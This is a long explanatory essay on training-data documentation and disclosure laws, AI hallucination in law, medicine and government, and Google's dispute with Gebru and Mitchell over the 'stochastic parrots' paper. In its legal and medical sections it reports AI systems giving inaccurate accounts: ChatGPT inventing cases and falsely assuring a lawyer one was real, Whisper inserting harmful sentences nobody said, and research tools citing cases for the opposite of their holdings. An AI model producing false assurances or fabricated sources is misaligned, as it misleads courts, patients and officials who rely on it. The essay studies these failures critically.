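Documentation could also show users which topics a model is likely to get wrong. Models make more mistakes about facts that appear rarely in their training text, so users who knew that a model had been trained on very little text about Nigerian tenancy law would know to check its answers on the subject. Without that knowledge, they can judge an answer only by its tone, which is the same whether the question is about Lagos or Los Angeles. Few users would study a dataset themselves, but journalists and independent testers could do it for them.

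### Data statements, datasheets and model cards

Bender, Gebru and Mitchell had each proposed a form of documentation before co-writing the parrots paper. Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements (2018) describe whose language a dataset contains, including the speakers' dialects and backgrounds. Gebru and colleagues' datasheets (2018), modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components, cover why and how someone made a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Mitchell and colleagues' model cards (2019) describe a finished model, its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups.

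Web text fits these forms badly, because nobody knows who wrote most of it. Dodge and colleagues therefore suggest documenting what a developer can find out: where the pages came from, what the text contains and what the filters removed. The removed text is the easiest to forget, and examining it led to the most important finding about C4.

Model cards have become standard among large developers, but their descriptions of training data are often generic. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, whose list of training data includes datasets that Google "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations". That description would fit almost any data the company could have used.

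Wan and colleagues score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness. The average score in 2025 was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were least open about the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages. The average score in that area was 15%, and eight of the 13 companies scored zero.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop overstates how much companies changed. The team replaced or rewrote all but nine of its indicators and made several stricter. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

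### Disclosure laws in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the EU's AI Office. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but authorities could not enforce it until August 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026) that they could find no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI, though small open projects had written good ones.

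Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Compliance has improved since March. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from AIAL, a Dublin research group that includes Blankvoort and Pandit, lists 80 published summaries. It also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the researchers found none. They grade each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. The table shows some of these grades beside the 2025 index's scores for older models from the same companies.

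| Company | 2025: disclosed how it acquired data | 2025: disclosed the data's properties | 2026 summary: transparency, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | None found for Granite 4.2 |
| Google | 33% | 0% | C+, C (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | C, D+ (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | D+, D+ (DeepSeek-V4) |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | C+, D+ (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% | C, C (Mistral Large 3) |
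| xAI | 0% | 0% | C, C (Grok 4.5) |

The law has made companies that had disclosed nothing voluntarily release some information. Their summaries are mediocre, at least by the Dublin group's own standards, and IBM, though open elsewhere, has not filed the required summary. The template may also limit what readers learn. Open Future, which had proposed a stricter version, complains that the official one accepts broad ranges instead of precise figures.

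California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) explains that it covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 and requires a "high-level summary" in 12 categories. Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) says these categories include the sources of the data, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, and how the developer cleaned it.

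Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California's training data law days before it took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argues that datasets are trade secrets, valuable because they are not public. It also claims that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. The state responds that the law regulates only commercial speech, since the disclosed facts help consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that a group of AI researchers supported the state, arguing that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data.

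A federal judge refused in March to suspend the law while the case continues, which left the constitutional questions open. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 18 November xAI asked an appeals court to reverse the refusal, and that the court had published no decision ten days later, so the law remains in force.

Its practical effect so far is small. In its disclosure, OpenAI says it trains on publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. A reader cannot learn from this whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on much text about Nigerian tenancy law. Orr argues that even a complete list of contents would leave out the decisions that matter, such as how a company's crawler selects pages and why its staff picked one filter over another. The C4 audit supports his point about filters,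 but Dodge's team could do it only because Google's researchers had published their filtering rules.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares such disclosures to nutrition labels, which advocates have long held up as a model. A nutrition label lets shoppers compare two cereals because it lists the grams of sugar in standard units, but neither OpenAI's paragraph nor Google's lets anyone compare two chatbots.

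### Whether a dataset can be too large to document

Bender and colleagues define documentation debt as having datasets that are "both undocumented and too large to document post hoc". One objection to limiting the size of datasets for this reason is that software can describe a dataset of almost any size.

Reading all of C4 would take one person about 5,200 years at 250 tokens a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year. After C4 was created, a small team still documented a good deal of it by counting, sampling and searching, so its size did not make useful documentation impossible. The team acknowledges that it left large gaps. It did not try to measure how much personal information or copyrighted text C4 contained.

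The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where Dodge works, has since gone much further with its OLMo models. It releases the models, their code and their training data, which runs to trillions of tokens. In 2025 it added OLMoTrace, a tool that finds stretches of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the training text. A user can click on one and read the documents that contain it.

OLMoTrace comes closer than any other tool so far to showing readers where a model's claim came from. But a match with a training document does not prove that the model relied on it, since the same phrase may occur in thousands of others, and the document itself may be wrong. If there is no match, the model may still have paraphrased something it learned. The tool is best for narrower jobs, such as discovering that an oddly specific statistic comes from a single anonymous forum post.

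Other projects also show that large datasets can be documented well. A public consortium in Switzerland trained the Apertus model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). AIAL gave Apertus an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. IBM earned every available point for its data in the 2025 index.

Mozilla looked at 16 notable "open" releases and found that none supplied the full description of training data that the standard definition of open source AI asks for. Wan and colleagues blame copyright lawsuits, which punish companies for admitting what they used, but note that firms with similar incentives make very different choices. A small dataset can be just as secret as a big one, which weakens the 2021 paper's advice to keep datasets small but supports its advice to plan and pay for documentation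 from the start.

### Whether post-training matters more

Another objection, which is partly right, is that the web text no longer matters much because post-training determines how an assistant answers, so a developer can correct for a lopsided collection later. Post-training can turn a base model that continues a hateful post in the same spirit into an assistant that refuses to, without any change to the original text. Bender and colleagues accepted in 2021 that further training might help a model keep up with social change, provided that somebody carefully chose the new data and tested the result.

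Hofmann's experiments show how narrow testing can miss a model's prejudice. Training on human ratings taught models to write politely about Black people, but they remained prejudiced against African American English. Anyone who checked only for politeness would have concluded that the problem was solved, and the politeness made the remaining prejudice harder to notice.

Post-training also uses data, and companies document it no better. The people who rate answers follow instructions about what counts as a good one, and those instructions shape a model's views at least as directly as Reddit's links once did. The 2025 index includes questions about these instructions, where the workers are and how they are paid, and about synthetic data, which developers increasingly use at this stage. These are among its 12 questions about acquiring data. OpenAI earned credit for one of the 12 and Anthropic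 for three.

For factual knowledge, the original collection of text probably still matters more than post-training. A few thousand rated answers can teach a model to admit that it knows little about Nigerian tenancy law, but they can't contain the law itself. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to give the same post-training to models trained on different collections. Outsiders can run that experiment with OLMo, because they have its data and code, but not with GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

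## Errors and safeguards in law, medicine and government

Bender (2023), in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a talk at a children's hospital in Toronto, asked when, if ever, text from a language model is safe, appropriate and desirable. She gave these criteria for a good use:

- Only the form of the text matters, or someone can check all of its content efficiently.
- Its fluency would not mislead anyone.
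- Someone can find and remove bias and hateful content.
- The text does not have to be original.
- The user has protected any private data that goes into the model.
- The developer treated its workers fairly and did not steal its training data.

For safe use, she also wanted documentation of the training data, thorough testing for the intended task, a clear label on synthetic text, and a person or organisation accountable for its content. She also wanted notice before any change to the tested version.

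Looking up a forgotten word comes close to meeting the criteria, and Bender suggested it in her talk on synthetic text seven weeks earlier. Suppose a nurse describes the cuff and gauge for measuring blood pressure, and the model generates "sphygmomanometer". She recognises the word at once, or checks it in a dictionary. She has typed nothing private, and nobody expects her to be original. Probably no leading model meets the criterion about workers and data, but that criterion concerns the developer's conduct and doesn't affect whether the nurse gets the right word.

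When a patient asks a chatbot whether she can double her dose of a heart drug, only the content of the answer matters, and she is asking because she can't check it herself. Bender judges that using chatbots to answer patients' medical questions fails on both accuracy and bias. She is more favourable to a chatbot that only gives patients access to a database of vetted information.

Bender thinks doctors could check a generated description of test results, but doesn't expect them to have the time. She concludes that synthetic text is almost never useful in high-stakes settings, including most medical ones.

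Her criteria leave out what would happen without the model. As before, let e be the model's error rate and d the share of its errors that a checker catches. If h is the error rate of whoever would otherwise do the work, and the errors are equally serious, the model and its checker are safer when

e × (1 − d) < h

Suppose the human error rate is 1%. A tool that is wrong 7% of the time is safer if checkers catch 95% of its errors, because only 0.35% of its answers are then wrong and uncaught. If nobody checks, even a tool that is wrong 2% of the time is more dangerous than the human. Bender's criteria are mostly about the share of errors that checkers catch, which is indeed often low, but nobody can judge a use without also estimating the tool's error rate and the human's.

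### Invented cases in court

The first prominent failure in law was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up (Nadia Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'." One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and received a false reply that it was.

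The model made the error, but the lawyer also relied on its output without looking for the case in a legal database, which would have exposed the error in minutes. Lawyers answer to the court for what they file, and the judge fined these two and their firm $5,000, but the prospect of punishment had not led them to check.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases. It contained 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he also includes some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

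Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". New cases also fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter when Robert's article appeared, a pace that would bring the quarter's total to about 200. Courts may take months to discuss a bad citation, though, so the latest figures could still rise.

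These figures are not error rates, because nobody counts the filings in which a model's research was sound or the invented cases that no one noticed. AI use is widespread at least among young lawyers. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students who work at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classifies 64% of his confirmed and suspected British cases as involving people without a lawyer, and 18% as involving lawyers. He warns that this does not establish which group makes more mistakes. That would require knowing how often each group uses AI in its filings.

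Lawyers can now come across invented cases in AI answers to ordinary internet searches. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, reports that a senior Crown prosecutor cited an invented case in a High Court dispute, and that the Guardian understands it came from such an answer. Two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory.

A citation to a nonexistent case is relatively easy to catch because a search for the case finds nothing. Demir (*Commit or Abstain?*, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database involved a real authority that did not support the claim. Someone has to read and understand the decision to catch that kind of error.

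### Research tools sold as reliable

Legal publishers offered retrieval from real cases and statutes as the remedy for hallucination, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) tested such claims with just over 200 questions registered publicly in advance. The researchers graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something.

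| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, so retrieval helped. But many of the remaining errors were hard to spot. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held. In another answer, it presented a defendant's announcement as the court's view. Every link in such an answer can lead to a real case, so LexisNexis's promise about linked citations could be true even of a tool that misstates the law.

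In several answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after generating the answer and suppressed those to overruled cases. With the citation, a lawyer could have discovered that the rule was no longer good law.

The tested tools date from spring 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the test did not include the publishers' newer products, CoCounsel and Protégé. The 17% and 33% figures are therefore evidence that the advertising was wrong in 2024, but a poor estimate of what a lawyer would get today.

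*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight retrieval systems, built from four language models and two search methods, on questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. The best combination, GPT-5 with a keyword search, made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20% of its answers on data protection and 8% of those on the civil code. The two weakest systems did so in nearly half of their answers on one of the subjects.

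On data protection, 1.5% of the best system's claims were faulty, but its answers contained about 18 claims each. If errors were randomly distributed across claims, the chance of at least one in an answer would be 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or about 24%, which is close to the 20% that Das and colleagues found. A long answer can therefore be nearly all correct and still need a full check. When the researchers gave GPT-5 documents retrieved by a different search method, the share of its data protection answers with at least one faulty claim rose to 36%.

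Newer models sometimes make more citation errors than older ones. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight successive ChatGPT models to draft 92 legal documents, then looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were to cases that didn't exist or had a different name. The figure fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, which gave readers more to check, and the cases were often more obscure.

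This seems to conflict with Charlotin's view that the recent decline in cases is largely due to better models and tools. Both findings may be right, because GPT-5.1 came out in late 2025, before the decline, and many lawyers use products that can search case law. The comparison is still a reason not to assume that the next model will solve the problem.

### How lawyers compare

Lawyers also make mistakes without AI. Liu and colleagues' citation checker found errors in briefs that lawyers submitted to state supreme courts before language models were in use, including rare cases of wholly invented citations.

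Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) provides the closest thing to a human baseline for legal research. The company gave 200 questions from law firms to four AI products and to lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The lawyers' answers scored 69% for a combination of accuracy, sources and presentation, and the AI products scored between 74% and 78%. The products averaged about 80% for accuracy alone.

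An answer could lose points for being incomplete, so these scores are not error rates. The lawyers wrote shorter answers and had fewer scores of zero than the AI products. Vendors could withdraw before publication, neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis took part, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI. Even so, lawyers working alone did no better on the same questions, which matters to anyone who would reject a tool because a fifth of its answers have faults.

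People can also do better work with these tools than without them. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, randomly assigned law students to use a retrieval tool, the reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI. Both kinds of AI improved the quality of the students' work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of six tasks. The retrieval tool did not add hallucinations. These were set tasks for advanced students, so the results may not apply to someone facing eviction without a lawyer.

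### Making someone check

Courts increasingly make whoever files a document responsible for checking it. New York's October 2026 guide does not require lawyers to disclose that they used AI, but they must verify every citation and document the check, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges extend the duty to people representing themselves and threaten sanctions that can end a case. In November, the federal appeals court for the 10th Circuit introduced mandatory human review of all filings that use AI, which Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026) calls unprecedented.

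By 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to a count cited by Magesh and colleagues. Requiring lawyers to verify their citations is more useful than requiring disclosure, because a judge who knows that a lawyer used AI still has to look up the cases. Some courts have not settled on a rule. Demir describes proposals in California and Texas, and Pennsylvania was considering one in November, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pennsylvania may require lawyers, other court filers to verify AI-generated citations* (2026).

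There is little evidence yet that these duties work. The number of new cases began to fall before New York and the 10th Circuit acted. Judges quoted by Liu and colleagues say that earlier, lighter sanctions did not deter people enough. The lawyers in *Mata* already had a professional duty not to mislead the court when they filed their brief, so a new rule may mainly remind lawyers of that duty. A rule also doesn't give people without a lawyer the skill to interpret a decision or a subscription to the database that contains it. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit where Hicks works, provides free tools for comparing citations with real court records, so people can at least check citations without paying.

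Software can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues put errors into excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with access to legal search tools. It caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It also missed nearly half of the citations that gave the wrong page. A lawyer could use such a tool to decide what to check first, but not to certify a brief.

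Demir tested a different safeguard, accepting an answer only when two kinds of model agree. He gave models passages from court opinions and asked which of several descriptions fitted the case the court was citing. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, he had removed the right description, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six ordinary language models still picked a description for 38% to 86% of those passages. He also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, and the lowest rate among them was 30%.

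When Demir accepted the best language model's answer only if a decision model chose the same option, the number of wrong citations halved. However, people then have to review the cases where the models disagree. The most cautious decision model also chose no option in 26% of the passages that did contain the right description. Demir used inexpensive models on a multiple-choice test, so law firms would need to try the method on real drafts.

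### Words that patients never said

In medicine, a false record can do harm even if nobody asks a model for advice. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran about 13,000 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. In roughly 1% of the transcripts, Whisper inserted phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these insertions harmful, for example because they described violence or made false claims about a person. In one recording, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed people.

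Older software ranked candidate transcriptions, but Whisper generates its transcript token by token, so it can keep producing plausible sentences when the recording contains only silence. It invented text more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that these speakers' longer pauses were part of the reason. Patients who struggle to speak are also less able to correct errors in the transcript.

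The recordings were interviews from a research collection, not medical appointments, so the 1% is not an error rate for hospitals. But the Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians used a Whisper-based note-taking tool from Nabla, and that the company deleted the original recordings to protect patients' data. So a doctor who finds a strange sentence in last month's notes can't play the recording to check what the patient said.

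Checking transcripts against the recording can remove most errors. Zhou and colleagues (2018) examined 217 medical notes that doctors had dictated to older speech recognition software. The unedited transcripts had 7.4 errors per 100 words. After professional transcriptionists reviewed them, 0.4 remained, a reduction of about 95%. The doctors' own review before signing lowered this only slightly, to 0.3. The last two figures are a useful baseline for how many errors remain in notes that people have carefully corrected.

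Today's tools go further and summarise the whole conversation. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 2025, one of two such tools reduced the time doctors spent on each note by about a tenth compared with usual practice, while the other made no significant difference. Doctors reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes, and the trial recorded one mild safety incident. The trial is evidence of a modest benefit when a doctor reads and signs every note, but it doesn't support filing the notes unread.

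### Patients with a chatbot

A model's medical knowledge may not reach the person who needs it. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

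When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The conversations show several causes. Some participants left out important symptoms. The models sometimes misinterpreted participants' messages, and they gave opposite advice to two people who described very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, telling one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but many participants did not include it in their answers.

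Bender was therefore right to doubt this use, but partly for the wrong reason. Many participants failed to recognise or use the correct part of a fluent answer, rather than trusting the answer too much. We also can't infer from the experiment how sick people behave, because participants were acting out a scenario. The models date from 2024, and newer ones might ask better questions. That would need to be tested with people, since the models' excellent scores when tested alone didn't predict the result.

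Models also repeat errors from medicine itself. Bender's talk cites work by Omiye and colleagues, who asked four chatbots nine questions about debunked race-based medicine, putting each question to each chatbot five times. All four gave some answers that perpetuated it. One question was how to calculate kidney function. American laboratories had long adjusted the result for Black patients, and US professional bodies recommended dropping the adjustment only in 2021. Doctors had made the same mistake for years, though they could at least update the formula in one place once they had agreed to.

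### Tools for doctors and nurses

Giving the model to a professional does not guarantee a benefit either. Goh and colleagues (2024) had 50 doctors work through difficult diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. As in Bean's study, people didn't make full use of the good advice available to them.

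The most encouraging evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, which built a tool with an OpenAI model and tested it. The tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a possible safety problem. The clinician makes every decision. Korom and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits, and independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

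The study counted these errors in written records. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better, and the study was too small to detect rare harms. OpenAI also helped to run it. But the study's comparison was with the care patients would otherwise have received, a comparison that Bender's criteria leave out.

The way Penda introduced the tool also mattered. Clinicians often left red warnings unresolved at first, but after managers began coaching them and tracking their responses, the share of visits that ended with a red warning fell from more than a third to about a fifth. Here the model checks the clinician's work, so a clinician who ignores it is no worse off than before. But clinicians may come to treat a green signal as proof that they have missed nothing.

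Regulators also treat professionals and patients differently. Under American law, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can avoid regulation as a medical device only if it is for health professionals and lets them review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The Food and Drug Administration kept that condition when it loosened its guidance in January 2026. In England, the health service's 2025 guidance on AI note-taking makes clinicians responsible for reviewing the output. Such rules largely don't cover general-purpose chatbots unless their makers market them for medical use, even though patients consult them about symptoms every day.

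### A government report with invented sources

In 2025, the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The government had paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for the report. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o and listed 127 references, down from 141. The firm also agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee.

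The model generated fictitious sources, and the consultants relied on them without looking them up. The first version also didn't disclose that a language model had been used in writing it. The department said that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true, but readers use an official review's references to judge whether to believe its findings, and the fictional ones gave them good reason to doubt the rest.

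Accountability worked in this case, although late and only in part. The report carried Deloitte's name, the contract let the government recover money, and publication allowed an outsider with the right expertise to find the errors. The same mistakes in an internal briefing might have reached a minister unnoticed. A junior employee could have checked that each reference existed in a day or two before publication, and this is one of the few checks that require no expertise in welfare law.

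Nobody knows how often consultants' reports contain false references, with or without AI, but there is a human baseline for the related task of summarising documents. In early 2024, Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, had staff and a Llama 2 model summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know AI was involved scored the human summaries 81% and the model's 47%. They complained that the model's summaries missed the point or emphasised minor details, and some thought using them would create more work. The trial involved only five submissions and a model that was weak for its time, so it is weak evidence about current systems. Any agency could repeat it cheaply with the model it plans to buy.

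A White House memorandum of April 2025 told American federal agencies to test AI before using it for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, to train those who oversee it, and to offer the people affected a human review or appeal where appropriate. An appeal lets people use what they know about their own case to challenge an error that both the official and the model missed. But they can do this only if the agency tells them what it decided and why. The memorandum also does not cover AI in national security systems, where the people affected may never learn that a model was involved in the decision.

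## How researchers, companies and governments received the critique

Google objected to the stochastic parrots paper before it appeared, and the dispute made the paper famous. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social effects of the company's technology. In September 2020 they learned that 40 colleagues had met to discuss the future of large language models without inviting anyone from their team. That month Gebru asked Bender whether she had written about the ethics of these models. Bender had not, so the two began a paper together. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the fullest account of what followed.

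### The order to withdraw the paper

Google reviews its researchers' papers before they go to a conference. Gebru submitted this paper for review on 7 October and received approval the next day, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. She also told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, about the draft. He replied that the subject was outside his area but that he would learn from reading it.

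In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia did not tell her who had objected. Gebru's manager read her a list of criticisms that he had been told not to send her. By Gebru's account, the critics complained that the paper treated some topics casually and was too bleak, and they claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described.

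Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise she would leave once her team was ready. The same day she emailed a mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for acting on them. The next night Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment at once, citing parts of the email as conduct unfit for a manager. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces Gebru's email.

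Google says that Gebru resigned, but Gebru says that Google fired her. She had raised the possibility of leaving at a later date, under a condition. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), she had asked to negotiate that date after her vacation, and Google cut off her email before she returned. "Resigned" is therefore a poor description, because she did not choose when she left.

Dean gave staff two reasons for rejecting the paper. The first was that the authors had given a day's notice when the company required two weeks. A group of Google employees used data from internal reviews to dispute that account of the rule, and Gebru wrote that she had alerted the public relations and policy staff before she started writing the paper. Dean's second reason was the paper's quality. He said the authors had discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored later work on efficiency,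 and had discussed bias but ignored recent ways to reduce it.

The complaint about quality had some substance. Yoav Goldberg, a computational linguist who read an early draft and the final version, thought the final one was much better. That suggests the authors could have fixed the gaps by revising, as researchers normally do when citations are missing. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and one academic who saw the submission called it "middle of the road".

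Simonite could not establish who had decided to block the paper, or why. One employee said resistance to research grew as it came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with teams that worked more closely with product managers. Google said managers had withheld their feedback because they feared Gebru would spread it within the company. The published paper states that seven people wrote it and that some had to remove their names at their employer's request.

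### Mitchell's dismissal and the aftermath

After Gebru left, Mitchell ran a program to search her work email for notes about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. The company accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies, including by copying confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems (Axios, *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

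Both accounts can be true, since someone can break a security rule while collecting evidence of discrimination, but neither is about language models. The evidence that Google fired Gebru over the paper is much stronger than the evidence that it fired Mitchell over it, although people often say it fired both for that reason.

More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest over Gebru's departure. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) reported that some outside researchers refused to review Google's papers. AI conferences depend on unpaid reviewers, and Google contributed more papers to them than any other organisation. Dean later apologised for not handling the matter "with more sensitivity", but the company also planned to involve lawyers and product teams more in research on sensitive or commercial topics.

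Another Google researcher, Nicholas Carlini, complained that company lawyers had altered a different paper on language models. He said their changes played down the problems it reported and removed references to Google's own technology. His complaint matters more for readers than the argument over Gebru's last day, because they can't see what a company's lawyers removed from its research on its own risks.

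### Whether size was the problem

Goldberg's *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (January 2021) endorses most of the paper but argues that the question in its title, about model size, is the wrong one. Small models can also waste energy, learn from bad data and repeat slurs, but people who read the paper as an attack on large models may conclude that small ones are safe. Switch-C had more parameters than some models that used more computation, so the number of parameters is a poor guide even to energy use.

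Gebru replied that "size" included the amount of training data. Goldberg answered that the paper shows only that a large dataset isn't necessarily diverse, not that a dataset can be too large. A commenter on his essay defended the concern about size, arguing that researchers might be able to test a model with 100 parameters exhaustively, but that fewer people can look for faults in the largest models because just running them requires expensive hardware.

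Goldberg is mostly right, since secrecy about data and misplaced trust in fluent text can occur with models of any size. Size matters indirectly, because larger models were the first to write fluently enough for misplaced trust to become a serious problem.

He also objects that the paper presents a political view as if it were neutral. He takes it to say that models should reflect the world as its authors think it should be, and he places those authors on the North American left. A model that reflects how people actually write is also useful. Historians may want to measure prejudice in old newspapers, a filter can't detect slurs if its training data contained none, and a novelist may need an offensive character.

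Several readers replied that Goldberg was attacking a position the authors didn't hold. The disputed passage describes what could happen if a model produces abusive text and someone publishes it. It doesn't call for banning any word from every model. The authors also criticized the blocklist used for C4 because it discarded harmless pages along with offensive ones, which supports this reading. Another commenter added that web text is not a neutral sample of how people write, so leaving it unfiltered is also a choice. Goldberg later acknowledged that readers who took the passage as advice about risks could agree with most of what he had written.

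A smaller but fair criticism is that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says little about who should decide which associations a model should reproduce when reasonable people disagree.

### The emissions estimate and energy per query

Bender and colleagues wrote that the environmental impact of models this large should be considered first. They cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues (2019) that an automated search for a better translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. They put an average person's emissions at about 5 tonnes a year.

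The estimate was much too high. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, published in April 2021, David Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times lower. Strubell's team had assumed that the search used full-size models and typical hardware, but Google had used a much smaller model and more efficient equipment.

So the search emitted less than one person does in a year. But Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, which is almost twice the figure they were correcting and about what 110 people emit in a year. The paper was therefore right that training a large model can emit a substantial amount of carbon, although its example was wrong. It could not have cited the correction, which came out a month after the conference. Strubell's team had to guess because Google had not published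 how much energy the search used, and Patterson and colleagues joined the call for researchers to report such figures.

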